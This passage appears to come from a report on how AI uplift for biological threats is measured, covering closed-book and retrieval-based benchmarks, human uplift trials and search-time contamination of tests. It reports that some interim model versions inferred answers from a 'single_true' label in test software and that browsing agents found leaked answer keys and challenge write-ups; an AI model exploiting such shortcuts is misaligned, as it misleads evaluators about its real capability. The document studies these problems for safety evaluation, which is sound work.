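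| Diagnosing a failed experiment | Working out why the spores died | A correct protocol for comparison, if anyone has published one |
| Planning over many steps | Designing a year-long storage trial | Plans of similar trials, which still need adapting |
| Carrying out work with tools | Running software that counts live spores | A manual |

A document can fully replace recall, but for the other abilities it provides material that the model still has to use well. For example, in SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, an AI agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the original tools' performance, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69% on the same six tasks. Both models had the papers, so access to documents can't explain the gap. But SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol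 Pre-Release Testing Report* gives Sol 82%, presumably on different tasks or with different supporting software, so the size of Astra's lead is uncertain.

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes another test of completing tasks rather than knowing facts. One task is to write code for a laboratory robot. On this test, GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology but sometimes submitted scripts with indentation errors, which reading more papers would not have fixed.

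The evidence on judgment and planning is mostly expert opinion. Three SecureBio scientists who spent about 22 hours with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 thought it handled conflicting papers well. Given a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study. That study was unpublished, so the model probably did not look up the plan. SecureBio was also impressed by Sol, but found that people still had to guide it because its judgment was limited.

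### Correct answers without the knowledge

A closed-book score can be too high as well as too low. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. This probably works because question writers lengthen the correct option with qualifications that make it strictly true.

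The earlier estimate that GPT-4 knew about 75% of the answers assumed that it guessed at random on the rest. If it instead picked the longest option, and that worked 46% of the time on those questions too, it needed to know only 66% of the answers to get the same score. Documents might then supply facts it lacked for about a third of the questions, but they could still raise its score by at most 18 points.

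O'Brien and colleagues made two corrections. First, they showed three other models the answer options without the questions, and dropped every question that all three still got right. This left 868 of the 1,273 questions. If the models had guessed blindly and independently, all three would have been right on only one question in 64, so the options must have contained many clues, unless the models had seen the test before.

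The second correction scores each answer separately, without showing the others. Every added word lowers the probability of the whole answer, so a long answer would usually lose to a short one. To correct for this, the software in effect averages over the answer's length:

score = (ln *P*₁ + ln *P*₂ + … + ln *P*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and each *P* is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. Suppose one answer has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has eight with a probability of 0.6 each. The first is more probable as a whole (0.063 against 0.017), but the second has the higher average log-probability (−0.51 against −0.69), so it counts as the model's choice. Removing questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, left 1,076 questions.

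In *Deep Ignorance*, hiding the answer options cut the unfiltered model's lead over chance to less than half of what it was on the standard test. The strongly filtered model scored 11 points lower with the options hidden than after the first correction alone, so the questions left after that correction probably still contained clues that a model could find by comparing answers. But hiding the options may understate what a model knows, because a model that knows a fact can give a low probability to an unfamiliar wording of it. A model's actual knowledge may lie between its two corrected scores.

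Asking for every correct option also makes guessing harder. With five options, at least one of them correct, there are 31 possible answers, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. Meta used both formats in a private test of knowledge for laboratory work. Its four models scored 70% to 77% on the 200 questions with one correct answer, and 29% to 42% on the 100 with several. Every model scored more than 30 points lower on the second set, though the format may not explain the whole drop because the questions differed.

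Shortcuts also exist outside question sets. OpenAI used to give models five designed proteins and ask which would bind to a target, without saying how many would. A label in the test's software contained the phrase "single_true", and some interim versions of Astra inferred from it that only one protein would bind. OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

Even when a model takes no shortcuts, its score measures only the first of the six abilities. Reflection AI reports that the models it compared scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on WMDP's chemistry questions, and cautions that a higher score doesn't show that a model could use its knowledge in a multi-step task.

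### How test writers measure troubleshooting

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical work with viruses, and about two-thirds of them need an image. Many ask what went wrong in an experiment. The writers chose methods with both harmless and harmful uses and left out overtly hazardous material. A model has to select every correct statement to get a question right.

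Human experts averaged 22% on the VCT. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than any expert SecureBio had tested. Sol later scored about 54%, and Astra scored 57.8%, the highest result SecureBio had seen.

Astra's figure excludes questions it refused, which is reasonable unless refusals are common enough to make the score misleading. For example, Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on a similar SecureBio test about human pathogens, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, and the ones it answered may have been easier.

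In the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a model has to find and fix an error in a common laboratory protocol. The test was originally multiple-choice, and the options gave clues about where the error might be. Without them, the model has to write its own diagnosis, which another model grades. Because the original protocols are public, Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that host them whenever a model could browse.

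OpenAI gave this test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. ChatGPT agent scored below their median of 42%. OpenAI describes a higher baseline, 54%, as the experts' consensus, which would mean the score from pooling their answers. But Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile, the score that only the best fifth of individuals exceed.

TroubleshootingBench uses no public protocols, only unpublished procedures from experts' own work. If a procedure came from a publication, the expert had to have significantly changed at least several steps. Each procedure has three questions that introduce a mistake and describe the result, focusing on physical details such as how to break up a tissue sample. Experts submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52 after checking their quality.

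Twelve other experts then answered 52 questions, one on each procedure, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score as its threshold. Models answer the same questions. If OpenAI also used this set for GPT-5, that model's one-point lead over o3 amounts to about half a question.

The same model performs quite differently on the three tests. On the VCT questions without images, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%, nearly double the experts' average. But Wallace and colleagues found that it fell short of the expert baseline at debugging protocols, even after they trained it to browse and to find errors planted in protocols. The choice of baseline explains part of the difference, since an 80th-percentile score is harder to beat than an average. The rest may come from the difference between recognizing a correct explanation and producing one. Someone with a failed experiment doesn't have a list of possible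 explanations to choose from, so the open-ended tests better reflect the help that person needs.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

TroubleshootingBench is meant to capture tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, who coined the term, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Simić, Olarte Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Web and Creative AI*, point out that this is a problem for language models, which depend on knowledge that people have put into words.

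Knowledge can stay out of documents for several reasons. A scientist may leave a detail out of a paper because it seems too obvious to mention, or may share it only in conversation. Other know-how, such as how a sample feels when it is ready for the next step, may be hard to put into words. Better search tools won't help in any of these cases until somebody writes the knowledge down.

Test writers focus on what an expert could explain if asked, as OpenAI did in the test it built with Gryphon Scientific. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer this test many times and scored its most common answer, its score did not improve. Voting would have corrected many random errors, so the model was probably missing the knowledge or making the same mistake each time.

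One objection is that such questions can't test tacit knowledge, because a written answer means someone has already put the knowledge into words. By Polanyi's definition, the questions then test ordinary knowledge that happens to be unpublished. A person could memorize every answer in TroubleshootingBench and still ruin the experiments. Publishing the answers would also turn the test into one of recall, which is a good reason to keep such tests private.

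One can reply that a safety test only needs to measure knowledge that people gain from experience and others usually lack. Advice that saves someone from several failed attempts is useful even if it can't teach them manual skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term in this practical sense, concluding that AI systems can provide some kinds of expertise that people usually build only through laboratory work.

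*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) traces the philosophical debate about machines and tacit knowledge from Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1972 that rules can't capture some know-how, to Budding, who argued in 2025 that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in one technical sense. Collins and Thorne were more skeptical in 2026. They argued that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through conversation in small expert groups, which language models currently can't reach. If they are right, a model could read every paper on a subject without learning which results experts privately doubt, so tacit knowledge matters for judging sources as well as for laboratory work.

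*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can study experts' decisions, find the patterns behind them and turn these into steps for novices. A model may therefore be able to learn what an expert knows even if the expert has never put it into words. But the model needs a record of what the expert did, and much laboratory work isn't recorded in detail.

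The practical reply seems right about advice, which is what a language model mostly provides. A high score on these tests is evidence that a model can give some of the advice an experienced colleague would, but it is weak evidence of whether a novice could follow that advice. The seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent expected it to help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience the most. They told OpenAI that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgment.

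### Does recall still predict the other abilities?

Since closed-book tests are cheap, they would still be useful if recall predicted the harder abilities. There is a good argument that it will do so less and less. In the earlier formula for accuracy with retrieval, the model relies on memory only when the search fails:

change in *A* = (1 − *p*) × change in *m*

A model that scores 10 points higher than another on recall leads by 5 points with retrieval if searches succeed half the time, but by only 1 point if they succeed nine times in ten. Better reasoning also helps a model use what it finds. Li's study of 201 models found that newer models of a given size reason better but recall little more, so a new model may be much better with documents than an older one with the same closed-book score.

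The opposing argument is that recall and reasoning tend to rise together, partly because larger models are better at both. Background knowledge also helps a model search and understand what it reads. Broad ability may matter more than exposure to a subject. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss. The model still performed about as well on general and biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data had no such reduction.

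Meta gave the same four models WMDP and several practical tests, which allows a small check. Two of the practical tests, on molecular biology and human pathogens, are SecureBio tests modeled on the VCT. In BioLP-Bench, a model must find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail. Meta doesn't report correlations, so the last row gives those implied by its scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

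| | WMDP biology | Molecular biology | Human pathogens | VCT, text only | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 41.8% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 47.4% | 48.1% | 40.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 38.5% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 12.5% |
| CWM | 78.1% | 32.7% | 31.2% | 23.8% | 17.7% |
| Human experts | – | 33.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | – |
| Correlation with WMDP | – | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

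All four correlations are positive, and CWM, the weakest model on WMDP, was also the weakest on the three SecureBio tests. But with only four models, even a correlation of 0.92 could easily arise by chance. The models also took these practical tests without documents, so the correlations measure how recall relates to troubleshooting and are only indirect evidence of how it relates to what a system with search can do.

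The top two rows support the first argument. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss were level on WMDP, but gpt-oss did better on every practical test and led by 13 points on the VCT. Meta ran gpt-oss at its high reasoning setting, while Maverick has no such setting. Reasoning could therefore plausibly explain the gap, though the models differ in many other ways.

Knowledge and troubleshooting scores also diverged in OpenAI's latest models. From Sol to Astra, the score on World-Class Biology, which depends heavily on rare knowledge, fell from 67.6% to 61.6%, while the score on VCT, which tests troubleshooting, rose by about 4 points. The human pathogen score hardly changed. World-Class Biology also requires inference, and this is only one pair of models, so the divergence may not last. For now, recall tests seem more useful for identifying weak models than for ranking strong ones, whose closed-book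 scores are often too close to tell apart.

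## If the documents are public, what does the model add?

A person might find the moss paper with an ordinary search engine. To measure uplift, researchers therefore have to compare people who have the model with similar people who have the same resources, usually including the web, but not the model.

### Uplift over search

Uplift over search is the difference between two probabilities:

uplift over search = P(success | person, model, search) − P(success | person, search)

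*P* stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The person appears in both terms because a model that helps a film graduate a great deal may help a virologist very little. Search appears in both because people can still search the web after a model is released.

Suppose a trial divides similar people into four groups and gives them all the same task, with these invented results.

| Resources | Chance of success |
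|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Search engine | 30% |
| Closed-book model | 25% |
| Search engine and closed-book model | 40% |

Uplift over search is 40 − 30, or 10 percentage points. A trial with only the first and third groups would suggest that the model adds 20 points, and one with only the second and third would suggest that it is 5 points worse than a search engine, but neither figure is the uplift over search. The model and the search engine overlap in what they supply, so together they add 35 points, less than the sum of the 20 and 25 they add separately.

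Now suppose the developer gives the model a search tool. People who have only the model might succeed 35% of the time instead of 25%, because the model can find documents it never memorized. People who also have a search engine might improve only from 40% to 42%, because they could already find many of those documents and paste them into the closed-book model. Retrieval would then add 10 points to the success rate with the model alone, but only 2 points to uplift over search. Uplift over search would rise more if the system found documents that its users would have missed.

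Trials often report ratios instead of differences. In the example with the closed-book model, the risk ratio is 40 ÷ 30, or 1.33. An odds ratio compares the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 0.67 with the model and 0.43 without it, so the odds ratio is 1.56. When a model helps, the odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio, so a reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a risk ratio will overestimate the benefit.

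### The case that retrieval adds little

O'Brien has withdrawn the remark in *Deep Ignorance* that people could use a search tool themselves, but the argument behind it is serious. Retrieval returns documents that somebody has already published. A person planning serious harm has web access, a strong motive and more time than the few hours a trial allows. They could therefore already get every document the system could supply.

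The history of bioterrorism gives the argument some support. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early trial with human participants, reports that dangerous information was easier to find online than the company had expected. Yet bioterrorism has been rare. OpenAI concludes that the bottleneck is more likely something else, such as laboratory access or expertise in the relevant science.

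A simple product makes the point clearer:

P(success) = P(has the information) × P(carries out the work, given the information)

Suppose someone using a search engine has a 90% chance of finding the information they need and, once they have it, a 5% chance of carrying out the work. Their chance of success is 4.5%. A model that supplied all the missing information would raise it only to 5%, while doubling their chance of carrying out the work would raise it to 9%. If the skeptic is right that carrying out the work is the harder part, better retrieval adds little to the chance of success.

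### What a person might still gain

The main reply is that a public document helps only those who find it, recognize its importance and understand it. For Gupta and colleagues, the worry is that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgment a nonexpert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan, even if the information is public.

A model could find obscure work for someone who doesn't know the right search terms. It could combine details from several papers, as ChatGPT agent did on SecureBio's literature questions. It could also explain a methods section to someone who has never read one, and do all of this in minutes.

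A model that finds and combines documents raises the first factor in the product, which may be much lower than 90% for a novice. Its explanations can raise the second factor, because a person who understands a procedure is more likely to carry it out correctly. The skeptic can answer that textbooks and videos also explain procedures, and that saving time matters little to a patient attacker. But an attacker who would give up or run out of money after six months may need a faster route.

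A trial could separate these possibilities by adding a group that gets a search engine and a folder of relevant papers chosen by an expert. If people with only a search engine did as well as people with the model, the skeptic would be right about that task. If the model group beat the search-only group but only matched the folder group, the model would mainly be helping people find documents. If the model group also beat the folder group, the model must be contributing something else, such as explanation. Giving everyone more time would show how much of any lead comes from speed.

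### Trials in which people write plans

The early trials asked people to write plans or instructions, which experts then graded. OpenAI's trial recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. In supervised sessions of up to five hours, each person completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Experts scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from participants who had GPT-4.

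With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although OpenAI notes that a single test of total accuracy would have given a significant result. Completeness scores were also slightly higher, perhaps because model output includes details that people find but leave out. Participants with GPT-4 took about as long as those without it.

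The biologists may have gained more because they asked more detailed questions. They also had a helpful-only version of GPT-4, while the students had the public version and lost time to its refusals. The trial can't separate these explanations.

In the same year, RAND, a US research organization, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a trial by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. As Gupta and colleagues describe it, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a model. The graders found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time). With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been clear. The RAND teams worked for much longer than OpenAI's participants, but both trials tested models from 2023 and are now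 mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic's planning trials of newer models gave more positive results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices showed notable uplift in trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The paper also notes that earlier uplift trials were very small, some with only 8 to 10 people. Anthropic has since reported a significant gain among PhD-level biologists, who on average earned 64% of the available marks with a model and 37% with only the internet. Even their best plans were not fully viable.

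### Good instructions without uplift

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger planning trial with 527 nonexperts, most of whom had taken at least one college course in the relevant science but had no degree in it. Each worked on one invented scenario involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, with or without an unreleased frontier model.

One group planned with the model from the start, a second planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second day. Gupta and colleagues could therefore measure both "generative" uplift, the model's help in writing a plan from scratch, and "revisionist" uplift, its help in improving an existing plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing whether the planners had used a model.

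To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant in both comparisons and equal at least 10% of the experts' scoring scale. Only the improvement in the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and it was below the threshold when retested.

The experts also judged the quality of the model's instructions, so readers can compare, more directly than usual, what a system provides with what it adds.

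| Domain | Instructions rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The model gave expert-level instructions about as often for chemical scenarios as for radiological ones. But people with the model did not write materially better chemical plans than people with a search engine. The skeptic would expect this if the search engine had already supplied most of what the planners could use.

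Two details of the design weaken that reading. First, the threshold was strict, so a model that helped people start plans but not revise them would show no material uplift. In at least one domain, the two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions. Second, the control group had a search engine instead of the model, and it is unclear from the description of the groups whether the model group could search too. If it couldn't, the trial compared a model with a search engine, like the third and second groups in the invented example, and may have understated how much the model adds to search.

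A smaller trial shows how a test can be too hard to measure anything. Reflection AI asked 20 novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, ten with its model Beam and ten with Kimi K3, a competing model whose weights are also public. Nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi group scored zero. Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The low scores are somewhat reassuring, but the trial had no group that used only the internet, so it couldn't measure uplift over search. One nonzero score among ten people is also compatible with a true rate of nonzero scores above 40%.

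### Novices at a computer

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from questions and coding tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, recruited 57 biology novices for eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten had backgrounds such as English, film and psychology. They answered questions from tests such as SecureBio's VCT, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each worked either with models or without them, typically on a single longer coding task.

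Participants in the model condition could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants in both conditions could search the web.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16 × more accurate" than those without, but this figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5% with search alone to about 17% with models, which is still a large gain. Scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the VCT and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a similar test about human pathogens. On both tests, novices with models outscored experts who had used only the internet, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90.

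Participants recorded their best answer every half hour. On most tasks, the scores of those with a model kept improving, while the scores of those without one hardly changed. This counts against the idea that a novice without a model would soon catch up by spending more time, at least over a few hours.

Only ten people answered the question sets, usually two per question, so the averages depend heavily on a few individuals. Another limitation is that the tasks were benchmark questions that a model could often answer by itself, so a novice could do well by copying its answer. Many novices would have scored higher if they had copied more often. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while the best model scored 49.2% without human help.

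### When everyone has the paper

One of Zhang and colleagues' eight task sets closely resembles the folder experiment. In Long-Form Virology, a design task in several parts, both groups received the published paper the task was based on and had time to study it. People with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was the only task set on which models did not clearly help.

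Zhang and colleagues suggest that because people were given the paper, the task tested reading rather than literature search. If so, much of what models contribute elsewhere may be finding the right paper. Models working alone on the same task, with web access but without the paper, consistently found suitable literature. This is consistent with the reply that retrieval helps novices who wouldn't find the documents themselves. But a model added little once people had the right document, which fits part of the skeptic's argument.

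The evidence is too weak to settle the matter. Only about 15 people did this task, some models refused to help, and the instructions accidentally left out a required part of the question. Participants also had up to 13 hours for this task, compared with at most six for each of the others, so the extra time may explain some of the control group's success.

Participants differed on which form of help from the models was most useful, with 35% choosing explanations of concepts and 25% choosing finding information. Zhang and colleagues used language models to code the participants' written responses and found that access to models made major corrections of errors more common, but did not clearly change how much independent research people did. They suggest that catching errors may explain the gains better than finding information does. If they are right, giving the control group better documents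 would not fully close the gap.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Answering a question about an experiment is easier than making the experiment work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether 153 novices could make experiments work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

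Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some biological questions. All participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that represent parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew the goal of each task but got no protocol, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

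The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing particles of a harmless virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

People with models did better on some other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). They also finished the task about six days sooner on average. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four of the tasks.

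After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a language model would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate reduction) to 2.62. They put the probability that the true effect is positive at 85.5%.

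### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, far fewer than predicted. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%.

The result is strong evidence against an increase as large as the 21.6 percentage points the researchers had planned for. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates, from about 10 points lower with models to about 7 points higher. Success remained rare among complete novices who had access to models from mid-2025.

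The trial can't rule out a smaller increase that would still matter. Hong and colleagues calculated that if models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, rising to 73% if models had tripled the odds. Doubling a success rate of 6.6% would add fewer than 7 percentage points, but twice as many people would succeed.

The combined estimate uses more of the data and gives a narrower range for the risk ratio, but it depends on assumptions about how the tasks are related. It also describes a typical task rather than a whole project. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to join the tasks into one workflow. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, since newer models, better software or more skilled users could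 change the outcome.

The participants were also novices, and a model could help experienced biologists more or less than it helped them. OpenAI's 2024 trial found larger average gains among experts, but it measured written answers. Testing whether the same holds for practical work would require a laboratory trial with experienced participants.

### Why the results differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, takes the two large novice trials to mean that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The difference between the trials is probably not just chance, because accuracy rose about 3.4 times in Zhang and colleagues' trial, above the ranges of both of Hong and colleagues' main estimates. The models' age can't explain the difference either, because both trials used leading models from mid-2025.

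The most obvious reason is that a written answer can complete a task on a computer, while a laboratory worker still has to carry out the instructions. A model's advice on growing cells doesn't give anyone the manual skill to do it, and much of that skill is tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Videos show correct technique, and the control group could watch them too.

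The laboratory tasks also gave novices less help in asking questions than benchmarks do. Experts write benchmark questions and include the relevant technical terms and details, so a novice can paste one into a model unchanged. In the laboratory, participants started with only a goal and had to notice what had gone wrong, decide which details mattered and describe them. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can capture details that a novice might not know to mention.

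Errors in the models' answers probably mattered as well. In the DNA assembly task, models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but they were not clearly faster at submitting a correct one. A wrong answer on a multiple-choice test loses one mark and doesn't affect the next question, but a novice in the lab may have no way to recognize an error until the experiment fails days later.

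Finally, the control groups differed in background and in their opportunities to learn. Half of the laboratory participants came from biological fields, while the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' question sets came mostly from the humanities and social sciences. The laboratory controls also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and could learn from their own failed experiments. The formula for uplift subtracts the success rate of people who have only search, so anything that helps those people reduces uplift, even if the model is just as useful.

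Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells. Participants chose how much to use the models, so this doesn't test whether more use helps, but it gives no sign that they were held back simply by using the models too little.

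### Did the models have search, and did the controls have AI?

The effect of retrieval on uplift depends on whether the model could run its own searches and whether the control group's search engine showed AI-written answers, which would have given the controls some help from a language model. Summaries of these trials often omit both details.

| Trial | Could the model search? | Could controls see AI answers? |
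|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | No | No, the rules forbade it |
| Zhang and colleagues | One tool could, Gemini Deep Research, with a limit of one request an hour | No, they used Google's "Web" tab, which leaves them out |
| Hong and colleagues | Not specified in the list of models | No, firewalls blocked them |
| Gupta and colleagues | Not specified in the description of the groups | Probably not, since they had a "traditional search engine" |
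| Reflection AI | Not specified | No internet-only control group |

For the RAND and Anthropic trials, the summaries by Gupta and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues settle neither point.

None of these trials gave one group a model with search and another group the same model without it, so they measure the uplift from models as a whole and can't show how much retrieval contributes. The trial by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to isolating retrieval, because participants used Gemini Deep Research on 37.5% of the tasks they did with models. But participants decided when to use it and may have saved it for the hardest tasks, so comparing tasks with and without it could be misleading.

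A model's own search tool may matter less in these trials than in automated tests. A person with a closed-book model and a web browser can find a document and paste it in, which makes the model open-book. That works only if they find the right document, so a search tool should add the most for novices who don't know what to look for and the least for experts who already know the literature.

Keeping AI answers from the control group makes sense for measuring what language models add to the web. But Google and other search engines now show such answers alongside ordinary results, so these controls had less help than many people get from a normal search. If a trial let its controls see AI answers, its estimate of uplift would probably fall, even though language models would be contributing just as much in total. The trial would then measure what one more model adds to the AI that people already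 have. Reflection AI examined a version of this question by comparing Beam with Kimi K3, and the result is relevant to releasing a new open-weight model when similar ones are already public.

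## How should a test account for retrieval, and what is done now?

A search tool can make a test more realistic, but it can also spoil it. If someone has posted the test's answers online, a model can copy them instead of working them out. Developers therefore sometimes turn search off or block certain websites when they test for dangerous capabilities, even if the product they are about to release can browse.

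### Looking up the answers

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains how browsing can contaminate a test. Deep research, a product based on an early version of o3, carries out long series of web searches. OpenAI designed many of its tests to measure whether a model can reason through a problem, but a model that finds the solution online gets the marks without doing so. Keeping test questions out of the training data no longer prevents contamination, because a model that browses can find answer keys, grading guides or forum discussions during the test.

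Hacking competitions provide the clearest example. In each challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and recover a secret string of text. Past competitors often publish their solutions. OpenAI ran deep research on more than 100 public challenges, then removed every attempt in which the model had come across hints or solutions. The table shows the success rate per attempt, from OpenAI's *Deep research system card*.

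| Level of challenge | With browsing | With browsing, contaminated attempts removed |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

After this correction, the scores with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other. OpenAI concludes that contamination caused most of the apparent gain from browsing.

Leaked solutions inflate scores more when a test allows many attempts. OpenAI's main measure counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. On that measure, browsing raised the score from 55% to 91% on college challenges and from 47% to 70% on professional ones. A model with a 10% chance of finding a published solution in each attempt has a 72% chance of finding it at least once in 12.

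Removing contaminated attempts afterward could make the corrected scores too low. A model probably finds write-ups more often for well-known challenges, so the remaining attempts may involve harder or more obscure ones. Two scores within the margin of error of each other can also differ by an amount that matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that before claiming no difference, safety researchers use equivalence tests, which check whether an effect lies within limits the researchers set in advance.

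A few leaked answers can also change how a model compares with experts. o3's score of 43% on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA was just above the expert median until OpenAI removed more contamination. The test has 108 questions, so one percentage point is about one question.

Contamination doesn't always raise scores much. On the same test, deep research scored 28% with browsing and 27% without. On WMDP's biology questions, it scored 90% with browsing and 87% without. Browsing therefore eliminated only about a quarter of its errors, even though the answer key and many of the original papers were online. This fits the earlier estimate that search has little room to improve a strong model's WMDP score.

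### How often does a search find the answer key?

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI measured this by running three search agents from the company Perplexity on three general tests, SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets.

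About 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were contaminated, compared with about 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. Access to the Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA questions was restricted on Hugging Face, but other people had posted open copies. Some of these copies lacked the original's canary string, a unique marker that helps developers keep a test out of their training data.

To check whether the contaminated questions were just easier than the others, Han and colleagues reran the agents on them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. A 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions lowers the score on the whole test by about half a point, which is still enough to matter when leading models are close together. Han and colleagues note that o3 beat o4-mini on Humanity's Last Exam by only 2.2 points.

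The total effect of search was much larger. Perplexity's deep research agent roughly tripled its score on Humanity's Last Exam when it could search. Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages published before each test's release, which could not include copies of the finished test. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell but remained well above the scores without search, so much of the gain probably came from legitimate sources. The date filter was imperfect, however, because some pages lack reliable dates.

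The 3% figure is probably too low for these agents, because it counts only copies with recognizable names on Hugging Face. It may be too high for search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved pages from that site, perhaps because their tools couldn't read its dataset previews. A developer that improves its search tool could therefore make contamination worse without changing the model.

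Developers continue to find cases of cheating after they publish scores. In February 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% because a better detection system had flagged three more cases.

### Answer keys and sources

Suppose a private test includes the question about moss spores. If a search turns up a leaked copy of the test with its answers, a correct response doesn't show what the system could do for a real user, whose question has no answer key. Finding the moss paper, however, is exactly what the system would do for a real user. A tester who blocks both pages measures memory and reasoning without retrieval, but underestimates what the product can do.

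OpenAI similarly counts a write-up of the same hacking challenge as contamination, but not a write-up of a different challenge, which may teach a useful technique. It also says it needs tests whose solutions are not in any source the model can reach, including the public internet. This is the right standard for testing reasoning, but applying it to questions about published facts would exclude what search contributes.

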